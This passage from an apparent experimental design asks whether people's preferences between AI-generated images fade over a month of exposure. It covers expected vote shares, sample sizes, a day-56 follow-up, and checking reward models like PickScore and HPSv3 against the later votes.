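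| Appeal that wears off | About 70% | Falls toward 50%, or below it | Starts near 70% and also falls |
| One group's taste | About 70% | About 70% | Close to 50% from day 1 |

The real starting share would probably be a little under 70%, because some of the selected pairs will have reached 70% by luck. Each group's baseline therefore has to be its own day-1 result.

A mixed result is likely, and the Bradley–Terry scale can be used to interpret it roughly. On that scale, a fall from 70% to 62% in the viewing group, with no change in the delay group, would mean that about 42% of the winners' average advantage had faded. Viewing could also make people's choices more or less consistent, which would change the split even if their liking stayed the same. Collecting some of the votes twice on the same day would detect this.

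Each of the three larger groups would cast 7,200 votes per round. Detecting a five-point change takes about 1,840 independent votes per group, which leaves some margin for correlation between votes by the same person or on the same pair. But each pair would get only 60 votes per group, too few to tell which individual pictures had lost their appeal.

Participants could also rate a few pictures for pleasure and interest each week, and choose one to receive as a print at the end. Another vote on day 56, after four weeks without the pictures, would help explain any fall in the original winners' lead. If the lead returned, people had probably just seen too much of those pictures. If it didn't, they may have noticed something during the month that they couldn't forget.

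Developers could also use the day-28 votes to check whether existing reward models such as PickScore and HPSv3 predict them as well as they predict the day-1 votes, and whether the tuned generator still beats its untuned version among people who have lived with images from both.
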